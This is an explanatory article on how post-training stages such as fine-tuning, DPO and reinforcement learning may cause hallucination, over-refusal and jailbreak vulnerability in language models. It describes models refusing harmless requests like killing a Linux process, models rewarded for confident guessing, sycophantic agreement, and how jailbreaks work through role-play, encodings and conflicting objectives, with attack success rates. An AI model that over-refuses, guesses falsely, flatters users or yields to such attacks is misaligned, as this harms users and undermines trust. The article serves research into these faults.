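# How Post-Training Contributes to Hallucination, Over-Refusal and Jailbreak Vulnerability in Language Models

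## The stages of post-training and the three behaviours

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue documents, mostly taken from the web, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. These assistants have three common faults: they state falsehoods as fact (hallucination), they refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), and they comply with prompts designed to get round their refusals (jailbreaks). Researchers suspect that post-training causes part of each fault, but pretraining, the choice of training data and the format of a chat may also contribute. Separating these causes requires some knowledge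 of what each stage does.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, even when the text is a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", a pattern that a base model may extend with "What is the capital of Germany?". The model may well have stored the answer, but pretraining doesn't train it to treat the prompt as a request.

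The Olmo 3 model family offers the best public view of the whole process, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. They included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in the midtraining mix. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on some assistant-style text, which makes the distinction between a model before and after post-training less clear.

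Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The data are prompts paired with example answers, wrapped in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's text stops and the assistant's begins. For one example the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the example answer, which is $T$ tokens long. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the answer's $t$-th token, having seen the prompt and the tokens before it. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92, and training pushes both probabilities towards 1. As Lambert explains, pretraining uses the same loss; the difference is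 that SFT skips the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict users' questions. The loss is blind to truth. It counts a wrong date exactly as it counts a right one, and it takes no account of whether the model had any means of knowing the date.

So much depends on what developers put in the answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier open recipe from the same institute that used 939,344 prompts, about 12% of them from datasets on safety and on requests a model should not comply with. The smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3 had 2.27 million SFT examples, of which safety data made up about 4%. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated its answers.

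The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (the "chosen" answer) and the other as worse (the "rejected" answer). For the prompt "How do I kill a Linux process?", the chosen answer might be "Find its number with ps, then run kill followed by that number", and the rejected answer might be "I can't help with harming processes."

People can rate the answers, but in open recipes models mostly do it. Lambert and colleagues collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. With this averaging, high scores for helpfulness and instruction-following can outweigh low scores for honesty and truthfulness. For example,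 a fluent guess that scored 5, 5, 2 and 2 on the four scales would average 3.5 and beat an honest "I don't know" that scored 1, 2, 5 and 5, which would average 3.25. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge. A large model wrote every chosen answer and a much weaker one wrote every rejected answer, for 200,000 prompts in all.

There are two main ways to train on such pairs. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score $r(x, y)$. Training the reward model increases $\sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, the estimated probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. The language model then writes new answers,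 the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on distance from the SFT model keeps the language model from drifting towards text that scores highly but that people don't like.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can pursue the same objective with no separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises

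$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The shift $s(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, which is positive if the answer has become more likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method ties the model to its starting point.

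In the Linux example, both shifts are 0 before training, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the helpful answer by 2 and lowers that of the refusal by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the term inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. If the judge had marked the refusal as better, the same formula would have trained the model to refuse.

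The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both often fall, and the rejected answer's falls further. Researchers don't understand well where the lost probability goes, but some think it goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

The last stage in the open recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name coined by Lambert and colleagues. Each prompt comes with an automatic check. For mathematics in Olmo 3, a rule compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise; for code, the check runs tests. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so training weights each right answer by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25. If all eight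 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. An "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

The label "verifiable" does not fit all of this stage in Olmo 3, because about a fifth of the 104,869 prompts are general chat, for which another language model grades the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, treats SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of modern post-training. The order of these stages varies. DeepSeek R1 went through a small SFT stage, large-scale reinforcement learning, more SFT and then more reinforcement learning. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading commercial models went through many rounds, and several recent recipes train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. "After SFT" may not refer to a single point in training for such systems, so work on individual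 stages relies heavily on open model families such as Olmo and Tülu.

### Hallucination and abstention

The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as "seemingly plausible but factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected responses". It distinguishes between factual errors, departures from the user's instructions and breaks in logic. Here, hallucination means the factual kind, a false statement presented as fact.

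In their formal version, every question $q$ has a set $F(q)$ of acceptable answers, and any response outside the set is a hallucination. Abstention, which means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question has none, therefore counts as a hallucination unless $F(q)$ includes "I don't know". Any study of hallucination has to decide how to score abstentions, and the decision can change the result.

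The usual test is a set of closed-book questions, which are short factual questions that the model must answer without documents or a search engine. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right, while another gets 38 right and 22 wrong and abstains on the other 40. The first model is slightly more accurate, but it makes 60 false statements and the second makes 22. A benchmark that reports only the share of right answers doesn't show this difference. If its score falls after a stage of training, the model may be making more false statements or only abstaining more often.

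Unanswerable questions test abstention directly. They may ask about an invented person or rest on a false premise, such as the year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize (she won two). The model should say that the question has no answer, and researchers measure how often it supplies one anyway. This test also needs a control, because a model that abstained on everything would get a perfect score, so researchers add questions the model can answer.

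### Over-refusal and jailbreaks

Abstaining means reporting a gap in knowledge ("I don't know who won that match"), while refusing for safety means withholding help the model could give ("I can't help with that"). The two are easy to confuse in practice because both leave the user without an answer, and a script that searches for phrases like "I can't" will count both. Training data can also mix them. For example, Lambert and colleagues list safety prompts under the same heading as other requests that a model should not comply with.

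Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request as though it were harmful. It drew wide attention in 2023, around the release of the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. Lambert reproduces an early case in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process and the model declines to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Benchmarks for over-refusal collect harmless prompts that sound alarming. XSTest is a small hand-written set that also includes unsafe prompts with similar phrasing, so that a model cannot do well by complying with everything. OR-Bench is much larger because language models generated its prompts. Both benchmarks measure over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

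A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a story or a role-play. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that the model does not refuse. This measure is crude because even a rambling, useless reply counts as a success, so stricter studies have a judge assess whether the reply would help someone do harm. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, so two studies of the same model can report very different rates if one allowed more tries.

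Neither score means much alone. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

### Calibration

A model that is often wrong does less damage if it signals when it is unsure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that "confidence" can mean the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, a figure it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), or a sign such as hedging. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not.

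The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. One sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and the last factor the gap between the share of that bin's answers that are right and their average confidence.

For example, a model's 100 answers might fall into two confidence bins. The model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.95, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.60, and 20 of those (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. The 15 wrong answers in the upper bin are confident errors, which are the most likely to mislead a user.

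A well-known flaw of calibration error is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. In the same example, the model was right 65 times out of 100, so its calibration error would have been zero if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.65. The result also depends on the choice of bins. Careful studies therefore report other measures as well, such as how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

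Developers seldom publish any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3.

### What it takes to blame a stage

If a fault is rare in the SFT checkpoint and common after DPO, the comparison shows when the fault became common but not why, because the loss, the prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the method of choosing between them all changed between the two checkpoints. Finding the cause requires changing one of these while holding the rest fixed.

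*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a related fault, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever its user believes. It reports that the rate of such agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through RLVR. The increase could have come from the DPO algorithm or from the preference data, so the researchers went back to the SFT checkpoint and ran DPO on separate portions of that data. Pairs that matched a stronger model's response with a weaker model's produced more of the habit than pairs chosen by a GPT judge. Because both runs used the same algorithm, at least part of the effect must come from the data.

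Ettinger and colleagues compared two training objectives using the same chosen answers. Further SFT on those answers alone lowered their model's average over ten capability tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with weak ones raised it to 72.9. They also ran RLVR with and without DPO before it. The average was 70.1 with SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added and 74.1 with both, so the two gains look roughly independent. On one test of difficult science questions, though, RLVR lowered the score by 3.1 points when it followed SFT directly and raised it by 1.6 when it followed DPO. These are single runs, and the reversal may be noise. If it is real, the effect of RLVR depends on the training that came before it.

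Noise tends to get too little attention. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on their 70-billion-parameter model, changing only the random seed, its average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A two-point difference between single checkpoints from two stages is therefore weak evidence about a stage's effect.

Some differences between checkpoints may come from the output format and not from changes to the weights. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and its predecessor may not. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) addressed this by testing the reasoning checkpoints of Olmo 3 once as usual and once with the chain of thought suppressed. The same study reports that the SFT stage of the non-reasoning Olmo 3 starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint. The non-reasoning model has therefore been trained on millions of examples that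 are not in its own SFT dataset, which can mislead comparisons between checkpoints.

When a deployed product over-refuses, the cause may lie outside the model. Lambert observes that the well-known refusals of 2023 partly reflected system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation, and that many chat services also run separate safety filters. He considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for over-refusal, since the developers' data guidelines set the balance the method was meant to reach. The DPO loss partly supports his view, since it works the same way whether the preferred response is a refusal or a helpful answer. Still, two methods given the same refusal data might produce models that refuse harmless requests at different rates, and only an experiment that changes the method while keeping the data fixed can settle that.

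## Theoretical arguments that training rewards guessing and leaves gaps in safety

Some predictions about these faults follow from the training objectives alone. The first argument concerns example answers that contain facts the model has not learned, the second concerns tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and the third concerns safety training that is narrower than pretraining. The first two arguments, which are about false statements, need a baseline because a base model makes errors even before post-training.

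### Errors that precede post-training

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum rate for one kind of error. They considered facts that follow from no rule, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a training corpus has 1,000 documents, each stating one such fact, and 200 of the facts appear exactly once. A classical statistical tool, the Good–Turing estimate, then puts the chance that the next document states a fact absent from the corpus at about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A model whose output matches the statistics of real text must therefore devote about 20% of it to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones (there are many lunches the stranger did not eat), so nearly all of that 20% will be false. In general,

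$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{\text{documents}} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

Calibration here applies to the statements a model generates, not to its answers on a test. The statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same frequency, on average.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but errors in the data would only raise the hallucination rate. It also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. That assumption fails for a person who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could infer tomorrow's lunch from the pattern. The bound sets no minimum rate for facts that appear many times or that follow from a rule, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala point out that most article titles appear in several places on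 the web, so their result doesn't explain why models invent references.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive a prompt and may abstain. They did so by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The test set for that task is half true statements and half plausible errors chosen at random. One can use a base model as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. In the simplest case, without prompts, the model's error rate when it generates text then satisfies

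$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability that real text gives them. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the model gave that group too much or too little probability, simply rescaling the group would lower the loss.

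For birthdays, the correction for valid answers is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a billion training examples state birthdays and 20% of them are about people who appear only once, the version of the theorem for arbitrary facts implies that a calibrated base model has an error rate of at least about 19%.

Some hallucination therefore arises before post-training. The bound doesn't rule out removing it later, because a model can escape the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Both papers reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which the model is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as the expected trade-off for fewer hallucinations. However,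 the chart measures calibration on a multiple-choice exam, not over generated statements. If post-training can remove these errors, why does it leave so many, and does it add new ones?

### Imitating answers the model does not know

In his 2023 talk "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT", reported by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can cause new hallucinations. He pictured a base model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. Suppose an SFT example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so the example teaches it to retrieve what it knows. Suppose another asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the model has never read about *Solo*. Training still raises the probability of the right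 answer, but the model has no fact to retrieve, so it learns to make up a likely-sounding title even though the example's answer is true.

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a forum post that was already in circulation by December 2021, puts the same idea in terms of probability. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. Let $h$ be something the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't. The best the model can do is to match the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over every value $h$ might take:

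$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing a response $x$ from this distribution amounts to sampling a value of $h$ from the model's probabilities and then responding as if that value had been observed. Suppose the question is when a minor novelist was born, and the model gives 1931 a probability of 30% and spreads the rest over other years. Every demonstrator knew the year and stated it plainly. A perfect imitator will also state a year plainly, giving 1931 in 30% of its responses and other years in the rest. It will never abstain, because no demonstrator did.

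In this example the model still gives the token "1931" a calibrated probability of 0.3, but the wording of its answer doesn't express that uncertainty. The imitation argument therefore predicts falsehoods stated without hedging. It doesn't by itself predict confident errors in the stricter sense of wrong answers to which the model gives a very high probability. A study that measures token probabilities and one that measures hedging could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about whether SFT did harm.

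Goldberg (2023) restates Schulman's argument in writing and makes the argument's weakest step easier to see. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know might memorise that answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it might generalise and learn to answer every question of that kind. Both outcomes lower the SFT loss on the example, so we can't predict from the loss which one will happen. Finding out requires experiments that fine-tune models on unknown facts.

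Removing unknown facts from the SFT data would not be enough to teach the model to answer only when it knows. Training on those facts contradicts the rule "answer when you know", but if the model knows every answer in the data, that rule and "always answer" fit equally well. This is a reason to add examples of the desired behaviour. Schulman wanted SFT data to include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. He thought this was feasible because models seem able, at least on simple questions, to estimate whether they know the answer.

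SFT data plausibly contain facts the model lacks, since the people who write example answers can't see what a base model has stored. Having another model write the answers doesn't solve this. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts than ChatGPT. Conversely, Goldberg notes that a model trained on another model's answers may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the other model abstained on them.

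So the risk of hallucination from SFT depends on how well the dataset matches what the base model already knows. The same examples could teach a small model to invent facts and a larger one to recall them, so "SFT causes hallucination" is too broad a claim even if every step of the argument holds.

Goldberg drew a stronger conclusion, that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, and wrote that the argument "provably holds". This goes too far, because SFT can also teach a model to abstain. Developers can ask a base model each question several times before training and write "I don't know" as the example answer wherever it keeps failing, though they would have to repeat this for every new base model. Reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it, so Goldberg suggests introducing the phrase through SFT first. Reinforcement learning also needs the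 right scores, and Goldberg proposes a very high one for a correct answer, a middling-to-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. According to Schulman, the reward models that OpenAI used at the time gave no useful signal of how much better one answer was than another, which made it hard to teach a model when to hedge.

### Scores that favour a guess

Most tests of language models use a simpler score than Goldberg's, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why hallucinations survive post-training. They compare the model to a student in an exam who gains nothing by leaving a question blank.

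If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average under this rule. A guess with a 30% chance scores 0.3, and even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365, or about 0.003. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing wins whenever there is any chance of being right. Now suppose that an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering becomes

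$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points, and the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) The table gives the average score for answering at several levels of confidence; abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
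|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable reply that contains a false statement. They propose adding a confidence threshold to the instructions of existing benchmarks, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", along with the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could then do well at every threshold by answering when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise, a policy they call behavioural calibration.

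The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, gives results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

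The same figures suggest that the reward for guessing can be small. O4-mini attempted 51 more questions out of every 100 and got only two more right. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways. Still, two points is no more than the range Lambert and colleagues saw when they repeated one SFT run with different random seeds. The incentive is probably stronger on multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

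The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to explain how a benchmark's scoring rule could affect a model's weights. Developers may choose data, settings and checkpoints by benchmark score, which would unintentionally favour models that guess. They may also use the same rule as a training reward, as in the mathematics part of RLVR for Olmo 3, and the arithmetic then applies directly.

Even then, the pressure to guess depends on how likely a guess is to be right. With eight attempts per question, a model that guesses blindly at birthdays will get all eight wrong about 98% of the time, and it learns nothing from a group of equal scores. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, about 94% of groups will contain at least one right answer, and training will favour that answer over any abstentions in the group. Such a reward should therefore encourage educated guesses far more than wild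 ones. The scoring argument does not establish whether a habit of guessing learned on mathematics would carry over to questions about people.

Kalai and colleagues did not measure any training runs in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and Vempala (2025) called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title. According to OpenAI, evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. The paper attributes hallucinations to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that its analysis doesn't separate the two empirically. A model may give a false answer because it has learned that guessing is rewarded, or because it can't tell that it is guessing. A new scoring rule would help much more in the first case than in the second.

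In a later test on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often when the prompt stated the scoring and gave partial credit for abstaining. Kalai presented these results in a lecture recorded in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026). The models evidently had some ability to hold back that they did not use by default, so ignorance of their own limits can't explain every wrong answer. But the experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the default of guessing came from SFT, a reward or pretraining.

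The lecture also covered a simple way to reduce errors by asking a model the same question twice and abstaining if the answers disagreed. This lowered both errors and accuracy. The cautious version had a better net score when the prompt stated the rubric and a worse one when it did not. A developer who adopted the method would have ranked lower on an ordinary leaderboard, which is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

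*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that incentives affect only the surface of the problem. It argues that hallucination is a structural consequence of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and that only a component added outside the network can eliminate it. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as eliminating hallucination. A model that says "I don't know" instead of guessing still lacks the knowledge, but it avoids making a false statement, which is enough under the definition of hallucination used here. The bound on base models gives the structural view little support, because its proof uses no property of transformers and applies to any method of learning the distribution of text.

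The grading argument best explains why hallucination persists. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and say only that it may make others worse. Showing that a particular reward makes a model guess more than it did before requires training on that reward and measuring the change, as later experiments on preference and correctness rewards do.

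### Conflicts and gaps in safety training

An error can begin in pretraining and survive post-training. Jailbreaks, by contrast, are failures of the refusals that post-training was meant to add, since a base model has no trained refusals for an attacker to get around. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for these failures.

Researchers call one proposed cause of jailbreaks "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims are usually compatible. An attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, for instance by requiring a form of reply that no ordinary refusal would fit. The model must then violate either the user's instructions or its safety training. Once it has begun to comply, its pretraining also makes refusal less likely, because the text it learned from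 seldom reverses course mid-paragraph.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn from web text to read an encoding, a rare language or an unusual file format, while its safety data contains no harmful requests in that form. It can then understand and follow such a request, because it was never trained to refuse one.

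Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from the spring of 2023. The main test set was 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. The best single attack on GPT-4, which combined several techniques, succeeded on 94% of the requests, and the best on Claude succeeded on 84%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The best attacks did about as well on 317 other requests that the researchers had not seen while designing them. The researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic reply as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

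To test whether competing objectives explain why jailbreaks work, Wei and colleagues altered two of their simple attacks so that the prompts kept their structure but no longer conflicted with a refusal. On GPT-4, success fell from 22% to 6% for one and from 25% to 0 for the other. Both drops fit the explanation, but with only 32 requests, they were from seven successes to two and from eight to none. The first could be chance, though the second is fairly persuasive.

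A comparison between models of different ability supports the mismatched generalisation explanation. An attack that encoded both the request and the reply succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attack mostly because it failed to understand the encoded text, not because it was better trained, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 was better able to understand the encoding but did not always refuse harmful requests written in it.

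The two explanations predict different effects of scale. If objectives compete, a larger model faces the same conflict, because developers still train it towards the same objectives. If safety data cover too little, a larger model may become more vulnerable, because it can read more formats and follow more complicated instructions while the safety data stay the same. Wei and colleagues speculated that a future GPT-5 might reliably follow text in a simple cipher that GPT-4 could not, which would create another gap in safety training. Greater scale could also help refusals generalise, which the hypothesis does not rule out. Their own results were mixed. For example, one popular role-play attack succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

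More safety data should help with gaps in coverage, but only for the kinds of request the new data cover. For example, there was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but other kinds of attack still worked. The model also refused a harmless control request placed inside the same role-play, so the fix caused some over-refusal. If objectives compete, extra safety data can make the model more likely to refuse, but an attacker can still exploit the other objectives. Enough extra safety data would presumably also make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

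Wei and colleagues argued that the conflict between safety and other training objectives is inherent in current methods. As evidence they cited InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, whose RLHF recipe penalised distance from the starting model and included a loss on pretraining text. Both terms can work against safety. The argument is weaker for recipes such as Tülu 3, where SFT already includes a large share of safety examples. Later stages then start from a model that refuses many harmful requests, and a penalty for moving away from that model helps preserve those refusals. How strongly the objectives compete therefore depends on the order of the stages and on where the safety data go, both of which developers can change.

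The coverage hypothesis is also difficult to test without access to the safety data, because it fits whether an attack fails or succeeds. If an attack in some format fails, the data may have included that format or refusal may have generalised to it. If the attack succeeds, it may be that neither happened. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that with proprietary models they had only "indirect confirmation" of their ideas, and they called for open replications of safety-trained models. With an open model, researchers could add refusals in one format to the safety data, change nothing else, and see whether attacks in that format stop working while attacks in other formats still succeed.

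## Comparing models before and after each training stage

One way to look for a training stage's effect is to give the same questions to the checkpoints before and after it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included an early example, a chart that Kalai and colleagues later reproduced. It compared the models on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The base model had an expected calibration error of 0.007, so its probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. OpenAI showed only these two points, so the chart doesn't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning caused the increase. It also doesn't show whether the final model was badly calibrated in general or only inside a chat.

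### Calibration and the chat format

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effects of post-training and chat format separately in six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each base model answered MMLU questions given as plain text. Its instruction-tuned version, meaning the model after all its post-training, answered them in the same plain text and then inside the chat template. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models in plain text and 0.22 with the template. Post-training therefore accounts for about 13 points of the 16-point increase, and the template for about 3. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the template, even as the models' probabilities became less reliable.

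These averages combine very different results. In plain text, Llama 3.1 70B's error rose from 0.057 to 0.080, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 0.062 to 0.384. Both models had been through post-training, so the damage evidently also depends on the recipe or the model.

A chat model's confidence in an answer can also depend on whether the answer is in the user's message or the assistant's, an effect that adding or removing the chat template doesn't reveal. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six instruction-tuned models questions with proposed answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They put the answer in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, in one version and in the user's message in the other. All six models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message. The average difference was 0.27 when the models used a verbal scale from "very low"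 to "very high", which was converted to numbers between 0 and 1. It was 0.18 when they gave a percentage and 0.16 when the researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities.

The researchers, not the models, supplied the answers, inserting each of the four options in turn, so the label alone produced the difference. Moving the answer to the user's message also improved calibration, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Three of every four inserted answers were wrong and the models were already overconfident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved it. The experiment also can't show which training stage produced the tendency, because it compares two prompts rather than two checkpoints.

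### Confident errors along the Tülu 3 sequence

Multiple-choice questions supply the right answer as one of the options. In open questions the model has to produce it, which is closer to how hallucinations arise in use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested 22,267 such questions, of which 12,509 came from PopQA, a set built from a database of facts about both famous and obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts. They measured the model's confidence in an answer of $T$ tokens by the geometric mean of the token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$:

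$$\bar{p} = \sqrt[T]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}$$

A wrong answer counts as a confident error if its $\bar{p}$ is at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these answers and confirmed that 493 were false, so few are scoring mistakes.

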